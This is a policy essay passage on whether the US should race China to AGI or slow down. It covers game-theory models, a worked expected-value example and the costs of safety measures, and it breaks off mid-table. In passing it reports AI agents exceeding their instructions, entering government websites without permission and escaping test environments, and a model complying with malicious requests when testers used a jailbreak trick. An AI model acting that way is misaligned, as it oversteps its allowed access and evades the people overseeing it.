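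They also let the game run over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have, and these returns can support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, speeding up alone gains 7 points after accounting for the danger. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as its ordinary returns exceed those from speeding up alone by about 0.8 points a round. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be 7 points. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. It isn't obvious that restraint would earn higher ordinary returns, since companies with newer models tend to win customers. But a country may also stay at the baseline pace because it expects its rival to punish any cheating by speeding up for good. In that case,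 when AGI is still unlikely in any one round, restraint holds if both countries earn more by holding back together than by rushing together.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and also finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why close races are dangerous

In RAND's model, countries have only two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice*, an older paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models teams that can choose any safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety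 level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and one with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

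| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and in most cases more teams do too. A higher µ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less. Surprisingly, information also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind will drop precautions to stay in front, while a team without that information can't tell whether dropping them would change the result. The last row is a partial exception. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information is safer than partial information, because a team that can see it is well ahead has room to be careful.

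American and Chinese developers have fairly close to full information about each other's models, at least the released ones, which outsiders can test within days. This complicates the argument for verification. Inspectors who reported that a rival was two months behind might cause the rush they were meant to prevent. Checking only whether each side was keeping to agreed limits would be safer, but inspectors may find it hard to do that without learning how capable each side's models are.

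The model also gives a good reason to want a lead. When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead therefore doubles the leader's precautions, until they reach that maximum.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built his argument on a lead of this kind. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He also called the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem and said that failure "could easily be catastrophic". His solution was for the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that it could "cash in" some of its lead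 for extra safety work. A developer that finds a serious flaw can fix it and stay in front if it has a two-year lead, but has to choose between the two if its lead is only two months. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

This argument treats the inevitability claim as a reason for caution, because if someone is going to build superintelligence regardless, the world is safer when the first builder has time to spare. Anthropic makes a similar case in *2028*, which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and blocked distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China can't match the American breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules and repair their software. In the other, Washington has done little and Chinese models are only a few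 months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, so America gains no security from developing the technology first.

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if America has a large lead. To show that it matters who is ahead, it points out that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also warns that AI could remove dictators' need for people to do their policing and spying, which has always limited their power.

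There are other arguments for racing. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than weak ones, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves, so slowing frontier development might slow safety work too. If AI cures diseases, every month of delay also means more deaths. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out both points before arguing against racing.

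The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma, totally confident and closed to contrary evidence. That criticizes Anthropic's attitude, but its argument could still be right. A more specific problem is that a country can gain a lead either by hurrying or by slowing its rival down. Almost everything Anthropic recommends, such as stopping chip smuggling and blocking distillation, slows China down, and none of it requires American developers to skip a safety test. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the lead that makes a team careful comes from skill. A team that gets ahead by giving up safety has lost the benefit the lead was supposed to provide. So the best arguments for having a lead are good arguments for chip controls but much weaker ones against pacing, and Amodei now supports both policies.

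### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind racing and argues that they make racing irrational. If superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other army, even nuclear-armed ones, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. China would have no such reason if it didn't see what was at stake, but then America would have no rival to race. America could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard because it would need so many chips and so much electricity. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

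They apply the same method to loss of control. For one country to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would have to improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up or step in. That speed would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. If the United States won a race to protect democracy from Chinese dictatorship and kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over Beijing, and could use it to end American democracy.

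This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts the premise of decisive advantage. It is much weaker against someone who wants an American lead for ordinary reasons, such as economic growth or better cyber defence. The prediction of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If Chinese leaders do dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to be racing to build it.

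Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could understand all this and still race. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, they will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If they thought it less than half as bad, and expected China to keep control of its system, holding back would be the better choice at the same odds. Katzke and Futerman propose reducing the 20 percent through an agreement that each side can verify.

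Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' prisoner's dilemma and change it in three steps. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes for one country:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner gains a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
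| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is an assurance game. They argue that racing is dangerous partly because, if it makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each level of capability before the next one replaces it. Testing is also much less useful in a race, because learning that a model is dangerous helps little if nobody is willing to hold it back. They doubt that a race would give any country a decisive advantage, partly because of the size of the lead required. If AI improves step by step, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate its rivals, and one step might be worth very little. Spies could also steal the leading model. An extremely rapid improvement could produce a large enough lead, but would also make it more likely that no country controlled the result.

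They count the dangers of a race only by lowering the score for both countries racing, so the game in their table remains a prisoner's dilemma until they also cut the reward for racing alone. That reward seems too high from the start. A country that races alone also rushes its safety work, so its score should fall too, as it does in RAND's model. Lowering that score from 4 to below 3 would be enough to produce an assurance game.

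The right-hand side of the table is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use their paper against the inevitability claim. In every row, a country that holds back alone scores 0, while it would score at least 1 by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that unrealistic, since American restraint would itself make China less likely to race. In 2025 they could point to small government investments and the free movement of researchers as signs that no real race had begun. But a person who says "China will build it anyway" denies that American restraint would influence China. So the paper is a good answer to someone who thinks a race is likely but a weaker one to someone who is sure of it.

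Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) identify three kinds of danger in a race. America might lose, since at most one country can win. The race might start a war, because each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and might let AI make decisions that people would have little time to think about. And both countries might lose control of what they build. Fear of defeat makes this last danger worse. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

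They also ask whether the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. The evidence since September is mixed. Trump has refused to slow down, but Anthropic has delayed its next model, which shows that a company will sometimes give up time for safety.

Competition between American companies is another obstacle, which arguments for a national lead tend to leave out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second-place team. For Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that team is usually another American company. A seven-month lead over China doesn't let any of them slow down for seven months if an American competitor is three weeks behind. They could slow down together, through an agreement or a law, but the inevitability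 claim is one of the main arguments politicians use against such a law.

### A worked example

These disagreements depend on a few quantities, and assigning them numbers shows which ones decide the result. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A catastrophe scores 0, a safe world in which the West leads scores 100, and a safe world in which China leads scores 40. The West can race or pace. In this example, China continues at full speed if the West races. If the West paces, China may continue or may slow down too.

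| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a Chinese lead if there is no catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West races | 20% | 5% | 77.6 |
| The West paces, China continues | 15% | 15% | 77.35 |
| Both slow down | 5% | 5% | 92.15 |

The value of racing is the 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average score in that case: 0.8 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40) = 77.6. The same method gives the values in the other two rows.

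Pacing loses the West a quarter of a point if China continues and gains it more than 14 points if China slows down. Pacing is therefore the better choice unless the chance that China continues is above 98 percent. Even someone who is 95 percent sure that China would build it anyway would do better by pacing.

The result changes a great deal if pacing alone gives up more of the lead, so that the chance of a Chinese lead is 40 percent instead of 15. A long halt could easily do this, since by the Institute for Progress's figures it would use up the whole American lead. Pacing alone is then worth only 64.6, and it beats racing only if the chance that China continues is below 53 percent. If China were certain to continue, pacing would lose to racing even if it removed every risk of catastrophe, because the 40 percent chance of a Chinese lead would lower its value to 76. The inevitability claim,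 if true, would therefore be decisive in this case.

The claim can also be true and make no difference to the decision. If the chance of a Chinese lead is 15 percent, as before, but pacing cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent even when China continues, then pacing alone is worth 81.9. That is more than racing is worth, so the West should pace whatever China does.

The next table changes the original example in several ways and gives the point at which the decision switches.

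| Change to the example | Pacing wins if the chance that China continues is |
|---|---|
| None | below 98% |
| Pacing alone cuts catastrophe to 10% | anything |
| Pacing alone leaves catastrophe at 20% | below 75% |
| Pacing alone brings a 40% chance of a Chinese lead | below 53% |
| Pacing alone brings a 40% chance of a Chinese lead but cuts catastrophe to 10% | below 61% |
| All three chances of catastrophe are a tenth as large | below 21% |
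| A Chinese lead scores 70 | anything |
| A Chinese lead scores 0 | below 79% |
| A slowdown by both cuts catastrophe only to 15% | below 95% |

The size of the risk makes the largest difference. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 2 percent instead of 20 should pace only if they think China will probably slow down too. This explains why people who agree about China can disagree so strongly about policy. Almost as much depends on how far a slowdown by the West alone would reduce the danger, and how much of its lead it would use up. The row in which the risk stays at 20 percent when only the West slows down follows RAND's assumption that one hurrying country causes all the danger. Even then, pacing is the better choice unless China is at least 75 percent likely to continue, because a slowdown by both countries would make the world much safer.

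Opinions about the Chinese government matter too, but less than the argument in Washington suggests. If a Chinese lead scores zero, as bad as a catastrophe, pacing is the better choice until the chance that China will continue anyway reaches 79 percent. Even someone with that view should therefore pace if they think there is a reasonable chance that China will follow. If a Chinese lead scores above about 43, which is a slightly milder view than the original one, pacing is better even if China is certain to continue.

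The example treats the West as one actor, ignores the benefits of getting useful AI sooner, and offers only two choices. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a third, preparing to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. The example also needs a forecast of what China would do once the West had begun to pace, not of what it does while America races.

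How much care that forecast needs depends on the other numbers. In the original example, two forecasters who put the chance at 40 and 70 percent would both choose pacing, so settling their disagreement would not change their choice. If pacing alone carried a 40 percent chance of a Chinese lead, one would choose pacing and the other racing.

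## Choosing measures that hold up whether or not China slows down

A government whose advisers disagree about what China would do can still look for measures worth taking either way. It can compare them by how much of the American lead they use up. The calculations below use the Institute for Progress (IFP) figure of 6.5 months for that lead. They also assume that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, the rate IFP's estimates imply.

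### Measures that cost days or weeks

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that state safety laws such as California's SB 53 would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a frontier model. These laws mostly require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if a model could.

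He began with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that ran such tests on budgets he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed it $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which made testing at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent. He expected demands for outside audits and chips that report their location to come next, and added perhaps another 1 percent for those. With both allowances, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

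IFP's rate turns percentages like these into time:

| Change | American lead lost |
|---|---|
| Training costs rise by 1 percent | about a day and a half |
| Training costs rise by 2 percent | about 3 days |
| Training costs rise by 10 percent | about 2 weeks |
| Training costs rise by 20 percent | just under 4 weeks |
| Compute advantage falls from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1 | about 7.5 months |

The last row is there for comparison. Alexander cites an IFP scenario in which relaxed chip exports cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about 2 to 1. Because that ratio covers only new compute, the loss would build up as the new chips came into use. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as arguing that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. Yet Sacks also worked to loosen the chip controls. Supporters of looser controls say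 that selling chips to China discourages it from making its own. Alexander replies that China has always taken foreign technology while also developing its own versions.

His estimate has only partly held up. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is ten times the top of Alexander's range, though it applies only to the monitored work. If that work took up half of a company's compute, the company's total computing needs would rise by 10 percent, which would shorten the lead by about two weeks.

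A bigger weakness is that Alexander measures everything in money. If a company is barred from using a new model for a month while testers examine it, and has nothing else useful to do, it loses a month however little the testers charge. OpenAI's stricter security standards have already caused significant delays to its research. If a model fails a test, the company also has to fix it or hold it back, which can take much longer than the test did. But that delay comes from dealing with a danger the test has found, so it would be strange to count it against testing. A fair revision of Alexander's figure is a delay of days for disclosure rules and weeks for serious monitoring, either of which would leave most of a 6.5-month lead.

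Protection against theft is the best of these measures if China continues at full speed, because a stolen model could erase the lead overnight. It is also useful if China slows down, since criminals and other governments steal too. Alexander points out that safety laws have done more than most laws to require this protection. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report how they secure their unreleased models.

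Reporting incidents takes developers very little time. When one company reports that its agents broke out of a test environment, its competitors can look for the same weakness in their own systems. Some of these lessons would reach Chinese developers. If the danger is loss of control, that would help America too, because an escaped Chinese system could do damage there. Reports about security holes would have to stay private until someone had fixed the holes.

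Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei proposed them in September as the step that would let others verify a promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that an evaluator who can only report a broken promise is much weaker than one whose report can lead to a fine. Congress could add the penalties without taking any time from research.

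Anthropic's delay in training its next model shows why outsiders need this access. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The writer still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors are therefore better protected than the public against a false claim about the delay.

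### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI has gone beyond testing and slowed some of its own development without waiting for China. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It said that the risks of developing models internally were growing and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

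On 20 September OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its most advanced models until 1 October after its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. That condition depended on OpenAI's own safeguards, not on any rival. During the pause the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

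Eleven days is less than 6 percent of a 6.5-month lead. Adding the August pause brings the total to 25 days, or about an eighth of the lead. This probably overstates the loss to the United States, since OpenAI stopped only some of its work and other American companies kept going. The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly, for its own reasons, without losing the lead to China. But because only one company paused, and only in part, they don't show how much of its lead the United States would lose if the whole industry slowed down, or how China would respond.

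Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues from OpenAI's troubles that pacing may slow a company less than it seems. By Parrack's count, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have together set OpenAI back weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might be as fast overall as rushing. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already slowed down and tightened security in August, and it still had to stop again a month later. A company would have to slow down enough to fix the underlying problems before it could expect to make up the time.

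### Slowing down within the lead

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China. If they give up more time than that, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he brought up the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed developers down, and called it "absolutely correct".

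Amodei's limit would usually make a slowdown by democracies alone too short to achieve what he hopes for. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The slowdown could last longer if Chinese developers also lost time. If they lost one month for every two that American developers lost, a lead of 6.5 months would cover a slowdown of 13 months, just over the minimum Amodei wants.

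Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even two years would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He and Amodei disagree here about how hard alignment is, so better evidence about China wouldn't settle the question.

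Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and thresholds that more capable models could not pass without better safeguards. The government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

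Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety and security work is exempt, which makes sense, but the company decides what falls under the exemption.

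Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long this would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier stages.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
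| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because each new model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later. The difference is small because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right. Lifland also assumed the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A company that could avoid the wait by calling each improvement minor would lose less time.

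If the model is right and China loses no time, a 60-day wait would use up about two-thirds of a 6.5-month lead by the time superintelligence arrives. That stays within Amodei's limit but falls well short of the year or two he wants. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run gains even less. Because most research continues while the big run waits, Lifland's modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay's main benefit was to free staff for security work, and Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

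If China continues, a waiting period gives people a few months to study each model before it helps build a more powerful one. If Chinese companies adopt the same wait, those months shrink the American lead little or not at all. But if a company released a model to the public on the first day of the wait, Chinese developers could distil it and use it for their own research while the company could not yet use it for its own. Congress could prevent this by delaying the public release of such models for at least as long as the wait.

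Lifland would rather limit how much compute companies may use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold. A threshold requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and the science for judging either is immature. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the related objection to pacing that nobody can measure the frontier. Inspectors can at least count chips. But better software lets a company do more with the same chips each year, so Congress would have to keep lowering a compute limit to maintain its effect.

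### Whether America's chips make pacing affordable

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute. He thinks its lead in compute is worth several years, and he considers its research lead of a few months much less important. He uses "pacing" to mean capping the compute that companies use for research while they continue to sell and use AI at full speed.

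His estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast fits a rule that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. By that rule, a leading American company could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. With 57 percent, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the other 43 percent for safety and security.

But the recent record gives some reason for doubt. If American companies had been doing research nearly twice as fast for several years, their lead should have grown by many months, but Epoch AI's measure shows no such steady growth since 2023. Parrack could answer that compute matters more now that AI does much of the research, or that Chinese developers made up the difference by copying. The second answer would mean that American companies could pace themselves without losing their lead only if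 they also got better at preventing distillation and theft. Parrack does want them to use the extra time to protect themselves against spies.

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. A single Chinese project would then have more compute than a leading American company, unless China's largest developer already held over 29 percent of the country's total. Parrack's figures are somewhat reassuring, though. If China put half its compute into research and a single American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If five American companies each matched China separately, it would have 13 times as much. The US government could also help its companies work together, although Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are legally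 difficult.

**Export controls might fail during a slowdown.** This is the most serious of the three, because without the controls the United States could lose the advantage that makes pacing feasible. Parrack's version of pacing reduces the danger somewhat because American companies would still want chips to serve their customers, leaving Nvidia less reason to look for buyers elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants tighter controls alongside a slowdown and supports three bills on chips. A careful government would strengthen enforcement before slowing research, and return to full speed if large numbers of chips started reaching China.

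**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** American companies could then put all their compute back into research. If they were three months behind and did research 1.9 times as fast as their Chinese competitors, they would catch up in a little over three months. It might take longer in practice because they would be doing the research with weaker AI. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to assign several defenders to every Chinese attacker. Having more workers helps with jobs like checking software for flaws, but it helps less if China's models are better or if an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

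### When a short delay could become a large gap

Recursive self-improvement could make an accident of this kind much harder to reverse. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automating their work could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If the true figure is 10, and China automates AI research two months before the United States because American developers slowed down, China will have made twenty months of progress at today's rate by the time the Americans automate theirs. If the figure is 2, China will have made four months of progress.

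The leader's advantage is also less useful for safety than it looks. If the United States got there two months before China, it would be twenty months of today's progress ahead, but it could still pause for only two months, because China would then make the same progress in that time. A government planning a slowdown should therefore measure its lead in calendar time, not by how much better its models are.

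Nobody knows how sudden the change will be. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which puts the company near the bottom of that range. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its successor without human involvement. But Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* predicts that limits would slow such a system at first, partly because some parts of building a model are harder to automate than others.

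This objection is a strong reason not to use up the whole lead before AI research is automated, but a weaker reason to reject every delay. Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, thinks the period of rapid self-improvement is when it will be "most important to go slowly and cautiously", and a country can do that safely only if it has some lead left. Slowing down now also has advantages, since researchers can learn a great deal from current models and companies can practise slowing down while mistakes still do little damage. A sensible compromise would be to use a small part of the lead now, mostly on security, and keep the rest until models can do most AI research themselves.

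### How large a lead is enough

Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead the United States needs, so she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She also quotes Amodei's advice to keep the lead "as large as possible". If that is the only standard, no lead will ever be large enough, and she warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

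The figure has to depend on the slowdown's purpose. It should cover the delay a measure causes, the likely error in measuring the lead, and a reserve in case China makes a sudden advance. Suppose a government allows 2.5 months for error and 2 months in reserve. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock expect to cause a 37-day delay, would then require a lead of 5.7 months. The 60-day wait would require 8.6 months. A government that puts the lead at 6.5 months should accept the shorter wait and reject the longer one. If it also counts models that companies have built but not released, it might put the lead at nearly nine months and accept both. These allowances are only illustrations, but they show how a government could use a required lead to decide which measures to accept.

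A government should choose the figure and the measure before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, opponents of a slowdown can pick the test on which China is closest, and supporters can pick the one on which it is furthest behind. A single Chinese release can also briefly shrink the measured gap by months, so a government could average several measurements before it acts. It should also decide in advance when to speed up again, for example if the average lead falls below three months.

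A fixed number of months would bind both sides. Someone who says a 12-month lead is enough would have to accept a slowdown once the lead reached 12 months. Someone who insists on 24 months, far more than any lead Epoch AI has measured since 2023, is in effect rejecting pacing and could be asked to defend that position. Supporters of a slowdown would have to end it when the agreed time ran out, even if they had not finished their safety work.

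Deciding how large a lead the United States needs leaves open what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead should be in and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China sped up in response, the United States could need a larger lead than it had planned for.

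### A halt by one side

Lifland argues for going further than Amodei. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill targets superintelligence, not AI in general, so much would depend on which systems the law covered.

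The argument for a halt is strongest if China is likely to follow, because the United States would then gain far more safety than any waiting period could provide. A halt would also let China see that the Americans had given something up. The argument is also stronger if the estimated danger is high.

If China continues, however, a halt would give up more of the American lead than any other option. Chinese developers would catch up after about 6.5 months, by IFP's estimate, though they might not pull ahead until some months later because they would no longer have a stronger American model to copy. Anthropic has argued that a pause by just one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

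Lifland's plan to resume if talks fail answers part of this objection, but he needs to know when they have failed. After Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, a treaty with no inspections took more than two years to reach. Talks of that length would last several times as long as the American lead. A three-month halt with a published end date would use up a little under half of that lead and still give China a chance to respond. Restarting might be difficult if the public had come to expect a permanent halt, while a company whose staff sat idle during the three months would press hard to restart early.

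A short halt is therefore risky because its value depends on how China responds, while security, testing and a short waiting period are useful whatever China does. A government that wants to try a halt should secure its models first, because a country that stops work while spies can still copy its best system may lose its lead even faster.

### What Britain and the EU can do

Britain and the European Union have little frontier lead to lose, and most of their rules don't slow American developers, so their governments can't reject a testing law at home on the grounds that it would shrink the American lead. They also can't expect much safety from their own restraint, because for them the claim that someone else will build it anyway applies to America as well as to China.

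Their best options are measures that protect people from AI built elsewhere. They can repair the software that runs hospitals and power grids, require companies to report serious incidents, and train people to examine frontier models. Britain already has such people at its AI Security Institute. These measures are worth taking if both superpowers race, and the evaluators would be even more useful if both agreed to slow down and needed someone to check that they were doing so.

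European governments can also make access to their markets depend on outside testing. Companies may respond by releasing their best models late in Europe, or not at all. European businesses would then lose some productivity, which would not be worth it if the tests found nothing that American or British testers had missed. Governments could avoid much of the delay by accepting one another's test results.

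The China argument is stronger against rules on how people use AI. Alexander contrasts safety tests for a few enormous companies with Colorado's AI law of 2024, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to carry out yearly assessments. He thinks a rule like that could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete best in applications. Europe's economy depends much more on using AI than on building frontier models. European politicians who worry about falling behind China have more reason to examine their rules on everyday uses, such as hiring, than to relax their rules for frontier developers. The rules on everyday uses may still be worth keeping, since they protect people from unfair decisions.

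Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that other countries could lose their say over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. Smaller powers still have some influence over that contest, and the Netherlands has more than most. By keeping its ban on selling ASML's best chipmaking machines to China, it helps preserve the lead that would allow the United States to slow down. It could tell Washington that it expects some of the time this lead provides to be used for safety.

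## Tying restraint to what China is seen to do

A country that slows down first can limit how much it risks on its rival's response. It can say in advance how far it will slow down, when the slowdown will end, and which events, or "tripwires", would make it speed up sooner. Tripwires only work if someone notices them in time.

Washington and Beijing already handle trade this way. Under a truce struck in October 2025, both lowered tariffs and export restrictions, and they have since extended it to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China also suspended, until a set date, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These concessions lapse unless they are renewed. Each government can also tell quickly whether the other is keeping its word,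 because importers know what tariff they paid and whether their gallium arrived. Limits on AI training would be harder to check, because a training run can't be observed at a border.

An end date reassures people who fear that a temporary slowdown will become permanent, because extending it takes a new decision. It also gives Chinese leaders a deadline for responding. Tripwires help prevent a policy from continuing out of habit after the facts have changed. The Manhattan Project had no tripwire for news about Germany, so the news changed very little when it came.

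### A sample commitment

Suppose the United States promises that from 1 February to 31 July 2027, each American frontier developer will use at most half as much compute for training and research as it used in January. Companies can still sell their existing models as fast as they like, and evaluators inside the companies check that they respect the cap. By the Institute for Progress (IFP) figures, halving compute would eventually take between 1.6 and 3.25 months off a lead of 6.5 months. Five events would change the cap:

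| Event | Response |
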